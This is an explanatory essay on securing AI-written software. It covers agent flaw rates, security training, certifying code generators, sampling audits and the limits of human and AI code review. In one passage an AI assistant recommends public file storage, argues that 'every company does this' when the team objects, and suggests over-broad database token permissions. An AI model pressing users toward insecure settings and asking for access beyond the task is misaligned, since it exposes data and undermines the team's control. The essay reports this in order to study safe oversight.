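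The production-ready prompt and the hardened harness reduced different flaws. The prompt reduced violations of hidden security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. The harness reduced incomplete change propagation from 13.3% to 3.3%, but forgotten obligations recurred as often as before, in 28.6% of runs. These groups are small (the forgotten-obligations group has only seven flaws), so the pattern is tentative.

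The professional prompt asked for the same feature as the short one but added technical instructions for building it, and this detail made security worse. From the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own security judgment. Suppose the clinic's manager borrows a prompt from a friend who programs, and it names the route for cancellations, the field that holds the appointment number and the table to delete the appointment from. An agent that does only what this prompt says won't check who is cancelling, so anyone can cancel anyone's appointment. The short request, "let patients cancel", leaves the agent to think about who is cancelling.

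In 22% of the 560 pairs of a flaw and a configuration, the three identical repeats didn't all give the same result. The same request to the same agent can produce a safe program one time and an unsafe one the next, which is a serious problem for certifying an agent once instead of checking each program.

The agent had explicitly recognised the risk in 90 (20.7%) of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back. In those runs, it often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of changing the code. A programmer might act on such a note, but the clinic's manager would probably never see a comment in the code. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness block completion until the agent has resolved any risk it has recognised. This would require no new knowledge from the model, but it would not help with the other four-fifths of the flawed runs.

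Halving the flaws doesn't halve the number of vulnerable programs. The median vulnerable application in the audit had six flaws. If an agent rebuilt it and each flaw had an independent 25.7% chance of returning, the chance of at least one returning would be 1 − 0.743⁶, or about 83%. With the production-ready prompt, it would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. These numbers are only rough, because real flaws aren't independent and the new version could have flaws that the old one lacked. But they show how an application can still have a high chance of being vulnerable after a large improvement per flaw.

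The 25.7% can't be compared directly with the 25.1% of Wu and colleagues. The first counts failures and the second successes, and the studies differ in other ways that matter even after converting one of the figures. Both used GPT-5.6-Sol, but the old flaw came back in 26.2% of its runs in the replays, while 72% of its working answers in the benchmark were vulnerable. The benchmark draws largely on difficult vulnerabilities in established projects, and the replays on ordinary mistakes in young applications. The benchmark's descriptions are also long and technical, about 250 lines for the smallest tasks, and may have the same effect as the professional prompt. Automatic attacks decided the result in one study and the researchers' own judgment in the other.

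### Training a model to look for hidden risks

Prompts only bring out what a model can already do, so researchers have also tried to change the model. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared a relatively secure model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a much smaller one, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had written working code. The smaller model usually stopped once the feature worked, and was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it.

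The researchers then trained the smaller model in two stages. In the first, it learned from 1,648 examples, most of them records of stronger models writing code. The set also included 95 examples of working out unstated security requirements before starting and 110 of writing tests that tell a vulnerable program from a secure one. These two kinds of examples seem to have helped, since training on a similarly large set without them gave lower security scores. Training only on examples of secure code improved security on one benchmark and lowered it on another.

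For the second stage, the researchers compared two methods. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and the training makes the better attempts more likely. A program that passed both the functional and the security tests earned 1 point, a program that worked but was insecure earned 0.5, and failures earned negative points. The training compares each attempt with the average for the same task:

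advantage = (points for this attempt − average points) ÷ standard deviation

If half the attempts are secure, the insecure ones score below the average and training makes them less likely. If every attempt works but none is secure, they all score 0.5 and the model learns nothing from them. This is most likely on tasks where the model is weakest.

The other method avoids that problem by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher version receives hints about the vulnerability, such as its type and how an attack would work, while the student version makes an attempt from the ordinary request alone. At each step, training shifts the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the student can learn even from a failed attempt.

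On 420 tasks that ask for web applications from scratch, the original model wrote working code for 33.7% and working, secure code for 18.5%. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 51.0% and 33.9%. More than half of the gain in working, secure code came from writing more programs that work, because the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 55% to 67%. On 100 tasks in existing projects, the hint method did best but raised the combined score only from 13.3% to 15.3%.

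The most encouraging result is that the training also helped with weaknesses it didn't cover. On 78 SusVibes tasks that involve such weaknesses, the hint method raised the combined score from 7.7% to 19.2%. The model had apparently learned more than a list of mistakes. Its ordinary programming also improved slightly, so security training doesn't have to make a model less useful. But Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, partly on examples from stronger ones, and a frontier model might gain less.

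### Giving the agent a list of requirements

Even a well-trained model has to guess which protections a program needs, whereas in many organisations security staff would first write them down as requirements. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested giving an agent such requirements just before it writes the code. The requirements are "governed", meaning they come from a maintained, versioned collection that records each one's identifier, source and applicable risk levels. A program matches words in the task against this collection and returns the requirements that seem relevant, but no code or solutions.

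The first experiment used 59 short Python tasks and Claude Opus 4.7. With the requirements, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. One task was to write a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. When given a requirement about controlled failure, the agent added an upper limit on the input. The version written without requirements had no limit, and when a test entered a million billion, it ran until the test harness stopped it after a minute.

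A language model judged these tests, and it passed both versions. It also marked every security test as passed for two programs that hadn't run properly. The second experiment is more trustworthy because it used real attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications with and without the requirements. Of the applications that worked, 17 of 26 (65%) were secure without the requirements and 18 of 21 (86%) with them. The requirements were chosen without knowledge of the attacks, but they did about as well as a prompt that named the weaknesses the attacks would try (85%).

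In absolute terms, though, the second experiment gained only one application that was both working and secure, rising from 17 to 18. The first gained six, from 12 to 18 of 59, which could still be chance. The requirements made the code stricter, and some of it then failed the functional tests. One application rejected the test's password, "pass1", for being too short. Another refused a login request that contained an extra field. Farinha argues that the tests are often at fault, which is fair for the password. But strict code is still a problem if it stops a clinic's patients from logging in, and ordinary coding errors broke two of the six applications that stopped working.

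The experiments are small, with one attempt per task, and the requirements come from Farinha's own manual, which no outside expert has reviewed. Still, the security results are consistent with those from the reminders, and they help explain why the professional prompt failed. Detailed instructions seem to crowd out security when they describe how to build a feature, but improve it when they describe what to protect.

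The agent can still miss whatever the list leaves out. In one of the web applications, an attacker could freeze the program with text that takes extremely long to search. None of the agent's 41 requirements covered this, and the attack worked just as it had without them. A list written for all software also can't contain one workplace's rules. It can include a requirement to check permissions on the server, but somebody at the clinic has to specify that receptionists may see the day's list of patients and only doctors may see the reason for each visit.

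## Certifying the generator or checking every program

Better instructions, training and models lower the share of flawed programs, but the clinic's manager needs to know whether one particular program is safe. Somebody could show once that everything the generation pipeline makes is safe, which would cover the clinic's app. Otherwise, somebody has to check the clinic's app and every other program individually. The Hasp Project's university slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, call this choice "Verify or Check?", and compiler engineers have faced it for decades.

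Vouching once is attractive because the cost doesn't grow with the number of programs. Aviation has the most experience with it.

### Qualified code generators in aviation

Aircraft software normally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that lists what developers must check in the requirements, the code and the tests. Some manufacturers draw a control system as a diagram and have a code generator translate it into source code, which engineers then review against the diagram. To skip that review, the manufacturer must qualify the generator, usually under a companion standard called DO-330. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts DO-330 as one way to qualify a generator.

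Pothon (2013) explains the steps in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. The project's engineers write down what they need from the tool. The tool's developers then write its detailed requirements, which must include every rule for turning the input into code. The developers review the rules and test that the generator follows them, and the project's engineers test the tool again where they will use it. These steps support only the claim that "What is in the model is in the code", where the model is the diagram, so the generator will still turn a wrong diagram into wrong code.

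Once engineers have qualified a code generator, they can skip some checks they would otherwise repeat for every version of the software. They still have to do others, such as working out the longest time the generated code can take to run. The qualification applies only to one named system, so the next aircraft project must qualify the generator again, although it can reuse much of the evidence.

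The amount of work depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group for these standards, a generator for the most critical software must meet 76 objectives. Most tools only check software, so they can miss an error but can't introduce one. They must meet 14 objectives, and their users don't need records of the tools' development.

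A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output. For example, aircraft projects can use ordinary compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, because the projects test the compiled program anyway. In principle, the same rule would allow a language model to write the code if people or qualified tools checked all of it. Pothon adds that a checking tool must cover every objective that applies to the output and shouldn't share errors with the generator, for instance through a common library.

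### Proving the compiler or checking its output

A compiler can silently turn a correct program into a faulty one. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a mathematical proof that it doesn't. Leroy explained in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) what the proof establishes. For every source program S and compiled program C:

Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

The formula means that if the compiler accepts S and produces C, then C behaves as S prescribes, provided S does nothing undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler may also refuse a program and report an error. A compiler that refused every program would satisfy the formula, so the proof doesn't show that the compiler is useful.

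The proof covers every program anyone will ever compile, which no amount of testing could do. Leroy and his colleagues split the translation into 14 passes and proved each one separately. In 2009 the proof left out the parser, which reads the source text, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. Verified versions of the parser and the type checker followed in 2014 and 2015.

CompCert was first released publicly in 2008, but even with a proof, it was not qualified for critical avionics until 2026, for a computer on the ATR 42/72 passenger aircraft. The project calls this "a huge effort". *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, a press release from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, says that proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code.

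*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) had proposed checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. The researchers objected that every change to a proved compiler means redoing the proof, which "freezes" the compiler's design. In their method, an analyser compares the source program with the compiled program after each run of the compiler. If the two correspond, the analyser writes a proof, which a much simpler program checks. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

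Their example is a small program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and reads the next number. The compiled version does this in a loop of several steps. In the middle of the loop its variables may not match those of the source program, but at one point near the end of each pass they always do. To prove this, the analyser has to show that the two programs match at the start, and that if they match after one pass they also match after the next.

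Leroy points out that an unproved compiler with a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, since the checker blocks every bad translation. But the checker will also reject some good ones, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike.

This arrangement would be hard to apply to AI agents, although it is appealing because nobody would need to understand their inner workings. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the comparison only because they knew exactly how their compiler laid out its code. They write that there is "no chance" of an algorithm that does this for arbitrary pairs of programs. The method also needs a source program with a precise meaning to compare against, and the clinic's source is a few sentences of English.

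Proof-carrying code doesn't need the source program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy that specifies precisely what programs may do and under what conditions. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver computes a logical formula from the program's instructions that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy, and then checks that the proof proves this formula. If the proof passes, the receiver can run the program without monitoring it.

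Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and a simple version of the core checker takes only a couple of pages of code. The receiver has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the program's sender. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program is still safe.

Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out which network messages an application receives. He wrote them by hand in assembly language, which is very close to the processor's own instructions, so they ran ten times faster than filters in the usual interpreted language. He doubted that his way of finding proofs would scale to realistic programs, and expected compilers to produce the proofs instead. AI agents can now write many proofs themselves, but somebody still has to write a policy that includes the clinic's rules, because a program that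 obeys every rule about memory can still show one patient's appointments to another.

### Why an AI agent is hard to certify

The aviation route depends on knowing every translation rule, but nobody can write down the rules by which a language model turns a request into code. CompCert's proof depends on the source program S having an exact meaning. A request for "an app where patients can book, move and cancel appointments" comes with no agreed definition of which programs are correct, so there is no equivalent theorem to prove.

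Testing the agent on typical requests is a weaker option that aviation also allows in some cases. In a scenario Pothon describes, engineers test a generator on representative inputs and rely on the results for similar ones. If the generator follows fixed rules, inputs are similar when they use the same rules. But slightly rewording a request to an agent can change the outcome, and the same request sometimes produces a safe program and sometimes an unsafe one. An operator could remove the randomness, but clinics would still word their requests differently.

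The model also changes often. If a developer changes a qualified tool, the FAA circular calls for an analysis of what the change could affect. A new rule in a conventional generator affects the code that depends on that rule, but a new model can change any line of any program. The operator could freeze the model to keep the certificate valid, but would miss the security gains that newer models have brought.

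A conventional generator is also easier to repair than an AI agent. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a generator that fills in templates to produce the code a drone's systems use to exchange data. When engineers find a mistake in testing, they correct the template, so the mistake doesn't return in later projects. An app builder that finds a missing access check can add a warning to its agent's instructions, but in Deng and colleagues' replays, some old flaws came back despite such guidance.

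A conventional generator accepts only certain inputs, but users can ask an agent for anything. The clinic's request for referral letters may be unlike any request the certifier tried.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, conclude that code accepted from a model with minimal review has "no path to certification" for safety-critical systems, though they think it may be adequate for low-stakes consumer software. Their system, FORGE, uses established modelling and verification tools to check each Java draft the model writes, and doesn't try to certify the model itself. Wei and Zhu call the resulting evidence a step toward certification.

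### What a clean sample can show

An auditor who can't explain how a generator works can still measure how often it fails. Suppose a fraction p of its programs are flawed and the auditor examines n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

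The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the auditor examines 3,000 programs and finds no flaw, the flaw rate is probably below 0.1%. At 100,000 programs a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 flawed programs a day. To support a limit of one a day, the auditor would need to examine 300,000 programs, or three full days of output, and find no flaw.

The true flaw rate could be far lower than the 0.1% bound, and would have to be for the generator to have a good chance of passing. A generator with a flaw rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 audits without a flaw only 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for one with a rate of 0.01%. A single flaw in the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited would have failed almost immediately, since 91% of them had a vulnerability.

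The calculation assumes that auditors catch every flawed program. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 200 flawed programs a day. In general, the bound is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of flawed programs that auditors catch. Nobody knows d exactly, and it is probably lowest for flaws that depend on unstated wishes, such as who at the clinic may see the reason for a visit.

The sample also has to be random and drawn from the same mix of programs that people will request later. Volunteers who submit their apps for audit are probably more careful than most. Even a perfect sample gives only an average, so if one program in a thousand is a medical booking app, every one of those apps could be flawed while the overall rate stayed at 0.1%. To make the same claim about medical booking apps, an auditor has to sample them separately and needs another 3,000 clean audits.

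The third assumption is that the generator stays the same. If each audit takes a specialist one day, 3,000 audits would keep a team of ten busy for more than a year. By then the app builder would almost certainly have changed its model, and the result would describe a generator that no longer exists. AI auditors would be much faster, but d would then depend on how good they are.

### A fixed core with small generated parts

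An app builder could avoid much of this problem by having the agent write less of the code. Experts would write and check a core that holds the data and enforces the important rules, and the agent would generate only the parts that differ between users.

*Bringing Robustness to End-User Programming* (Baron and Girard, 2026) describes an early version of this idea, with tools that date from around 2001. In GenBuild, an expert writes the core in an ordinary programming language and attaches conditions to its functions. In a noughts and crosses example, one function reports what is in a given square and requires row and column numbers from 1 to 3. GenBuild uses these conditions to automatically create a simple interface with a button for each function. A user who can't program then designs a better interface on top. GenBuild checks the conditions before each call to the core, so the user can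 experiment without fear of crashing the program.

For the clinic, the core might have functions to book an appointment, cancel one and list a patient's own visits. Each would check who was signed in before acting. The agent would write the screens, the reminders and the order of the steps. If it failed to hide a cancel button, a stranger could press the button, but the core would reject the request. Deng and colleagues found about three-quarters of the broken access control flaws in server code, which is where a core like this would replace the agent's work. Ten thousand clinics could share the cost of checking the core. A flaw in it would expose all of them, though a single repair would fix it everywhere.

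The arrangement works only if the generated code has no other way to reach the database, so something outside that code has to enforce the boundary. It also leaves some flaws in place. For example, if a generated page runs code typed by a hostile patient, that code could act with the receptionist's permissions, and the core would process its requests as ordinary ones from the receptionist.

The other weakness is that users want things the core's designers didn't foresee. GenBuild could build only single-screen applications. If a clinic wants referral letters and the core has no functions for files, the clinic has to wait for the experts to add them or let the agent write that part without the core's protection. Commercial pressure would push the app builder towards letting the agent write it.

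### Analysing many variants together

A vendor that makes a variant for each customer may be able to check all the variants together. Researchers on software product lines study families of programs that share a code base and differ in which optional features are switched on. Checking the variants one at a time soon becomes impossible, because 33 independent on-off features give 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) variants, more than one for every person alive.

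Checking each feature by itself takes little work but misses faults that appear only when features are combined. Suppose a booking system has one option for family accounts, which lets a parent see a child's appointments, and another that emails a summary of all visible appointments to the address the clinic has for the household. Each may be safe alone, but together they could reveal a teenager's confidential visit in an email that the whole family reads.

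Product line researchers therefore also analyse the family as a whole. The code base contains the code for every feature, and each piece has a condition for when it is included, such as "family accounts on and email summaries on". The analysis goes through the code once and keeps track of these conditions. A solver, which is a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical conditions, then checks whether any permitted choice of features lets someone read an appointment without passing the ownership check. If the solver finds one, the vendor learns which variants are at risk. If it finds none, then none of the 8.6 billion variants has this flaw, provided the analysis models the code correctly.

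This works because the variants share most of their code and the list of features is fixed. Neither is true of apps that an agent writes from scratch. Two clinics' booking apps may do the same things with entirely different code, so analysing one tells the analyst little about the other. If a vendor's agent adds each customer's change to the common code base as an optional feature, the vendor can keep analysing the variants as a family, but each addition requires a new analysis and the solver may eventually take too long. If the agent edits a separate copy for each customer, the copies diverge and the vendor has to check each one.

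### An assurance case for one program

Most per-user software will need both shared and individual evidence. Safety engineers combine evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about the system. The claim can concern almost anything. For example, one FAA report contains an assurance case for DO-330 itself.

For the clinic, the claim might be that patients can see and change only their own appointments. If the app uses a fixed core, the argument could have four steps:

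| Step | Evidence | Applies to | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core refuses requests about another patient's appointments | Expert review, tests or a proof | Every app on the core | A new version of the core, or a flaw found in it |
| The generated code reaches appointments only through the core | A check of this app's code and hosting settings | This app | Any change to the code, its libraries or the settings |
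| The person signed in is the person using the app | Tests of the sign-in service, and a visit to the clinic | Partly shared | A shared login, or a new way to sign in |
| The access rules are the ones the clinic and its patients want | A written list that doctors, receptionists and some patients have approved | This app | A new feature, a new kind of staff member or a change in the law |

All four steps have to hold. A perfect core doesn't help if both receptionists use one account on an unlocked computer.

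*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for when such evidence should count. Each piece must identify the exact version of the program by its digest, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if they do. It must also list what would make it out of date, such as a change in the requirements, the tools or the environment. If nobody knows whether a change affects a piece of evidence, the engineers should repeat the check. Each kind of evidence may support only certain claims, so a list of an app's libraries can't show that the app meets its requirements, and a review by a language model can't count as review by an independent organisation. Passing one test can't make up for failing another. The proposal is a design with a reference implementation, and Koch doesn't claim that it has made real systems safer.

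Under these rules, the clinic's spring request for referral letters would invalidate the second and fourth steps even if the agent never changed the appointments page. The core's evidence would remain valid unless the letters needed a new core function. In that case, the experts would have to re-examine the core for every clinic that received the new version.

Replacing the model invalidates any evidence about how reliably the agent writes code, including the 3,000 clean audits. The checks of the clinic's existing app remain valid because its files haven't changed, but they lapse the next time the manager asks for a change and the new model edits the code.

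## Code review by people and by other agents

In a security review, someone who knows how attacks work reads a program's code and looks for ways to misuse it. A reviewer of the clinic's app would probably start with the messages its server accepts, and ask who can send each one and what happens if the sender enters someone else's appointment number. These questions can expose a missing ownership check within minutes.

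A reviewer can also object to a bad plan before anyone carries it out. Koul describes two such cases from a video tool that a colleague at Thoughtworks had prototyped with AI. The AI recommended making the file storage public, which could have leaked unreleased marketing material. When the team objected, the AI replied that every company does this, and it offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused. It also suggested giving one of the program's accounts permission to create access tokens for databases that the tool didn't need. The team noticed this before running the code.

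Ordinary code review often has a purpose other than security. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from 32 reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior and only made the code harder to understand or change. A program can therefore pass an ordinary review even if no one considered attackers.

### What it would cost to read everything

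The best-known figures on how fast reviewers can read code come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* summarises 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. It concludes that reviewers should read no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that they get worse after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the programming blog mikeconley.ca, the study also showed that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

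The median application that Deng and colleagues collected has 8,254 lines. A specialist who reads 400 lines an hour and charges $100 an hour would take about 21 hours to review it, at a cost of about $2,100. A vendor with a million users would spend a fifth of a cent per user on that review, but the clinic would pay the whole bill for an app that replaced a cheap subscription.

Lovable's users were building 100,000 new products a day in late 2025. Reading all of them would take:

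100,000 products × 8,254 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ÷ 8 hours a day ≈ 258,000 full-time reviewers

Deng and colleagues found that about 11% of the applications they examined were live on the internet. If only that share were reviewed, 29,000 reviewers would be enough.

This is a rough estimate. It treats every project as median-sized. Many Lovable projects are probably smaller than those in the study, which excluded the smallest programs, but a few huge ones would pull the average up. The estimate also assumes people read for eight hours a day, seven days a week. If three hours a day is more realistic, the number rises to almost 690,000. Lovable's output has also grown by about 70% since then. The reading rate dates from 2006, covers defects of every kind, and comes from the company that sold Cisco its review tool. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, Lovable alone would need about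 26,000 reviewers.

*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), an essay by a developer who runs many agents at once, recommends reading only the dangerous parts of the code, because nobody can realistically read everything that agents write. If the sign-in code, access rules and database code made up a tenth of the clinic's app, reading them would take two hours. However, the dangerous parts are hard to find, since a flaw can be a missing check in code that nobody thought to read.

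### Shared libraries and one-off code

When users share the work of review, fixes also accumulate. Gonze argues in *Novel security risks from generated code* that libraries stay the same long enough for people to find and fix their security problems, and each fix remains for the next user. Generated code is new every time, so the same mistake can return in the next program. OX Security makes a related complaint in *The Claude Code Security Promise*, that agents often write their own version of what a well-tested library already does.

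Programmers who defend generated code reply that hardly anyone reads the libraries they use either. A typical web project contains hundreds of thousands of lines of other people's code, which the programmer chose because it was popular. The xz case of 2024 supports their argument. An attacker spent about two years making helpful contributions to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, and then planted a back door in it. An engineer found it only because he investigated why his logins had become half a second slower.

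The reply is right about what programmers do, but the argument still holds as long as one person finds the flaw and the repair can reach everyone else, as happened with xz. If the clinic's app has a flaw, only the clinic's staff and patients might stumble on it, and repairing it helps nobody else. The argument is much weaker for an obscure package with few users, which may get no more scrutiny than the clinic's app. It is strongest for widely used code where a flaw would be dangerous, such as code that signs people in.

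Written security guidance in the agent harness more than halved the recurring flaws in Deng and colleagues' replays, so Gonze's further claim that fixes can accumulate in generated code only through retraining the model now looks too pessimistic. An app builder can add each new lesson to such guidance within a day. But the guidance affects only code that agents write afterwards, while a fix to a library can also reach programs that are already running.

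### Review queues in practice

Companies with engineers on staff are also struggling to review the code their agents write. The *AI Engineering Report 2026*, from the software company Faros, uses two years of records from 22,000 developers, according to Hyrax (2026). Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* cites the report's findings that the median time a proposed change spends in review rose by 441%, the average change grew by 51%, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31%. These figures come from vendors and don't show that AI caused the whole increase.

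Such queues are plausible given how much code one programmer can now produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which one programmer reported committing 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week, up from a few hundred. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 25 to 50 hours to read one week of that work. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

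On GitHub, most of the code that agents propose gets no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest were reviewed only by AI. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

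In projects where both people and agents submitted changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', which suggests that reviewers don't neglect agents' work in particular. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also reports a small difference, with projects merging on average 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of humans' without human review. So human review was already patchy before agents arrived, and agents have greatly increased the amount of code that can be merged without it.

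The counts may also overstate how much people review agents' work. In Duma and colleagues' comparison, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with less than 2% of those on human work. A more basic problem, raised in *3100 Opinions*, is that the person who approves an agent's change is often the person who requested it. If the agent is merely a tool, that person is reviewing their own work. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people and AI produced together had no review or comment from anyone else.

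*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, which seems to conflict with the long queues at companies. Agents' changes in that study were slightly smaller, so they may have been easier to accept, or reviewers may have looked less carefully. The study's data on merge times can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

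The companies that build the models have the same difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The security company StrongDM has gone further and banned human review of its agents' code.

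Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. If nobody can, work on that piece stops until somebody understands it. The proposal is meant for AI laboratories, and the clinic's manager would fail such an audit. It would make more sense to question the app builder's engineers about the default access rules they give every customer, since those are few enough for a person to understand.

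### What reviewing agents catch

Agents can read much faster than people. GitHub says that more than one in five reviews on its site involves an agent, according to *Agentic Code Review*. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection altogether.

Deng and colleagues audited 200 live applications and found vulnerabilities in 91% of them. Their audit also provides unusually detailed figures on the resources reviewing agents use and how often the agents are wrong. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, once with each of two sets of written security instructions. Across all 200 applications, the audits used 2.85 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), or about 14 million per application. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is enough to read the median application more than 150 times, though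 agents use many of their tokens on instructions, reasoning and rereading. The computing time was about 39 minutes per application, compared with 21 hours for one human reading.

The agents wrote far more reports than there were flaws:

| Stage | Reports remaining | Average per application |
|---|---|---|
| Four audits by agents | 11,150 | 56 |
| Researchers merge duplicates and drop flaws that AI didn't introduce | 2,125 | 10.6 |
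| Another agent tries to exploit each flaw | 1,287 | 6.4 |
| Two researchers examine what is left | 1,186 | 5.9 |

The first large drop is weak evidence of false alarms, because four audits of the same program naturally report the same flaw several times. The later drops are stronger evidence, since the researchers judged that 939 of the 2,125 distinct candidates (44%) were not exploitable. An owner who received the unfiltered list would have had to work out which four or five of about eleven warnings to ignore.

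The agent that tried the attacks did most of that sorting, removing 838 candidates, and the researchers removed another 101. About 92% of the reports that reached a person were therefore real. That is accurate enough that someone without an expert might have an agent repair everything on the list. Most of those repairs would be necessary, although each one could break something.

The two researchers still each had to examine 1,287 candidates, and the paper doesn't give the time this took. If one specialist needed 20 minutes per candidate, an average application would take just over two hours, compared with about 21 hours to read the median one in full. Checking 100,000 new applications a day would then take about 27,000 specialists. On these assumptions, agents reduce the human work by perhaps nine-tenths, but that still leaves far too much for experts to check every program.

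Someone checking the list of reported flaws can spot false alarms, but not flaws that every auditor missed. To estimate how many flaws their system misses, Deng and colleagues ran it on Juice Shop, a web shop that OWASP makes deliberately vulnerable for training. It found 95.7% of the known flaws, which is a high recall (the share of real flaws that a search finds). But if an application has six flaws and the agents have an independent 95.7% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all six is 0.957⁶, or about 77%, so almost a quarter of such applications would still have at least one flaw after the audit.

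The true recall on ordinary applications may be lower. Juice Shop's flaws are public, and the models may have learned about all except those disclosed after their training ended. In the blind check of 20 ordinary applications, outside experts found nothing that the agents hadn't already reported. By the same three-over-n rule used for clean samples, this puts the miss rate below 15%, but only for flaws that the experts could find themselves.

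Other tests of reviewing agents give very different results, depending on the code and the model. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed small hardware designs, half of them correct and half with a bug. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

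The upper end of that range would make a reviewer almost useless where bugs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 modules have a bug and a reviewing agent catches 48 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the correct modules, it raises 19 false alarms, and most of its warnings are real. If it rejects 59% of them, it raises about 560 false alarms, and only about one warning in 13 is real, so a programmer will soon stop reading the warnings.

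AI reviewers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of code. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI evaluators that IBM used in production on 100 generated programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. The evaluators detected about 45% to 63% of the errors. The researchers then had experts list the kinds of errors that the models missed, and wrote a rule-based program that checks for more than 30 of them. The models in this study are older than those in the hardware benchmark, which probably explains some of the difference in scores. Even so, a high score on one type of code is weak evidence that a model will review another type well.

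### Why a second reviewer may miss the same flaw

If one reviewing agent misses some flaws, the natural remedy is a second one. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If half of each reviewer's misses are common to both, 5% of all flaws get past both reviewers for a shared reason. Each reviewer also misses another 5% on its own, and by chance these separate misses overlap on about 0.3% of all flaws. The joint miss rate is therefore about 5.3%, so 53 of 1,000 flaws would survive instead of 10. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't reduce the rate below 5%.

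Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs them all and follows the majority. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran a million random tests on each version.

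Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three radar points lay on a straight line. The angle between such points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. The mistake is easy to make, and the programmers had not copied from each other.

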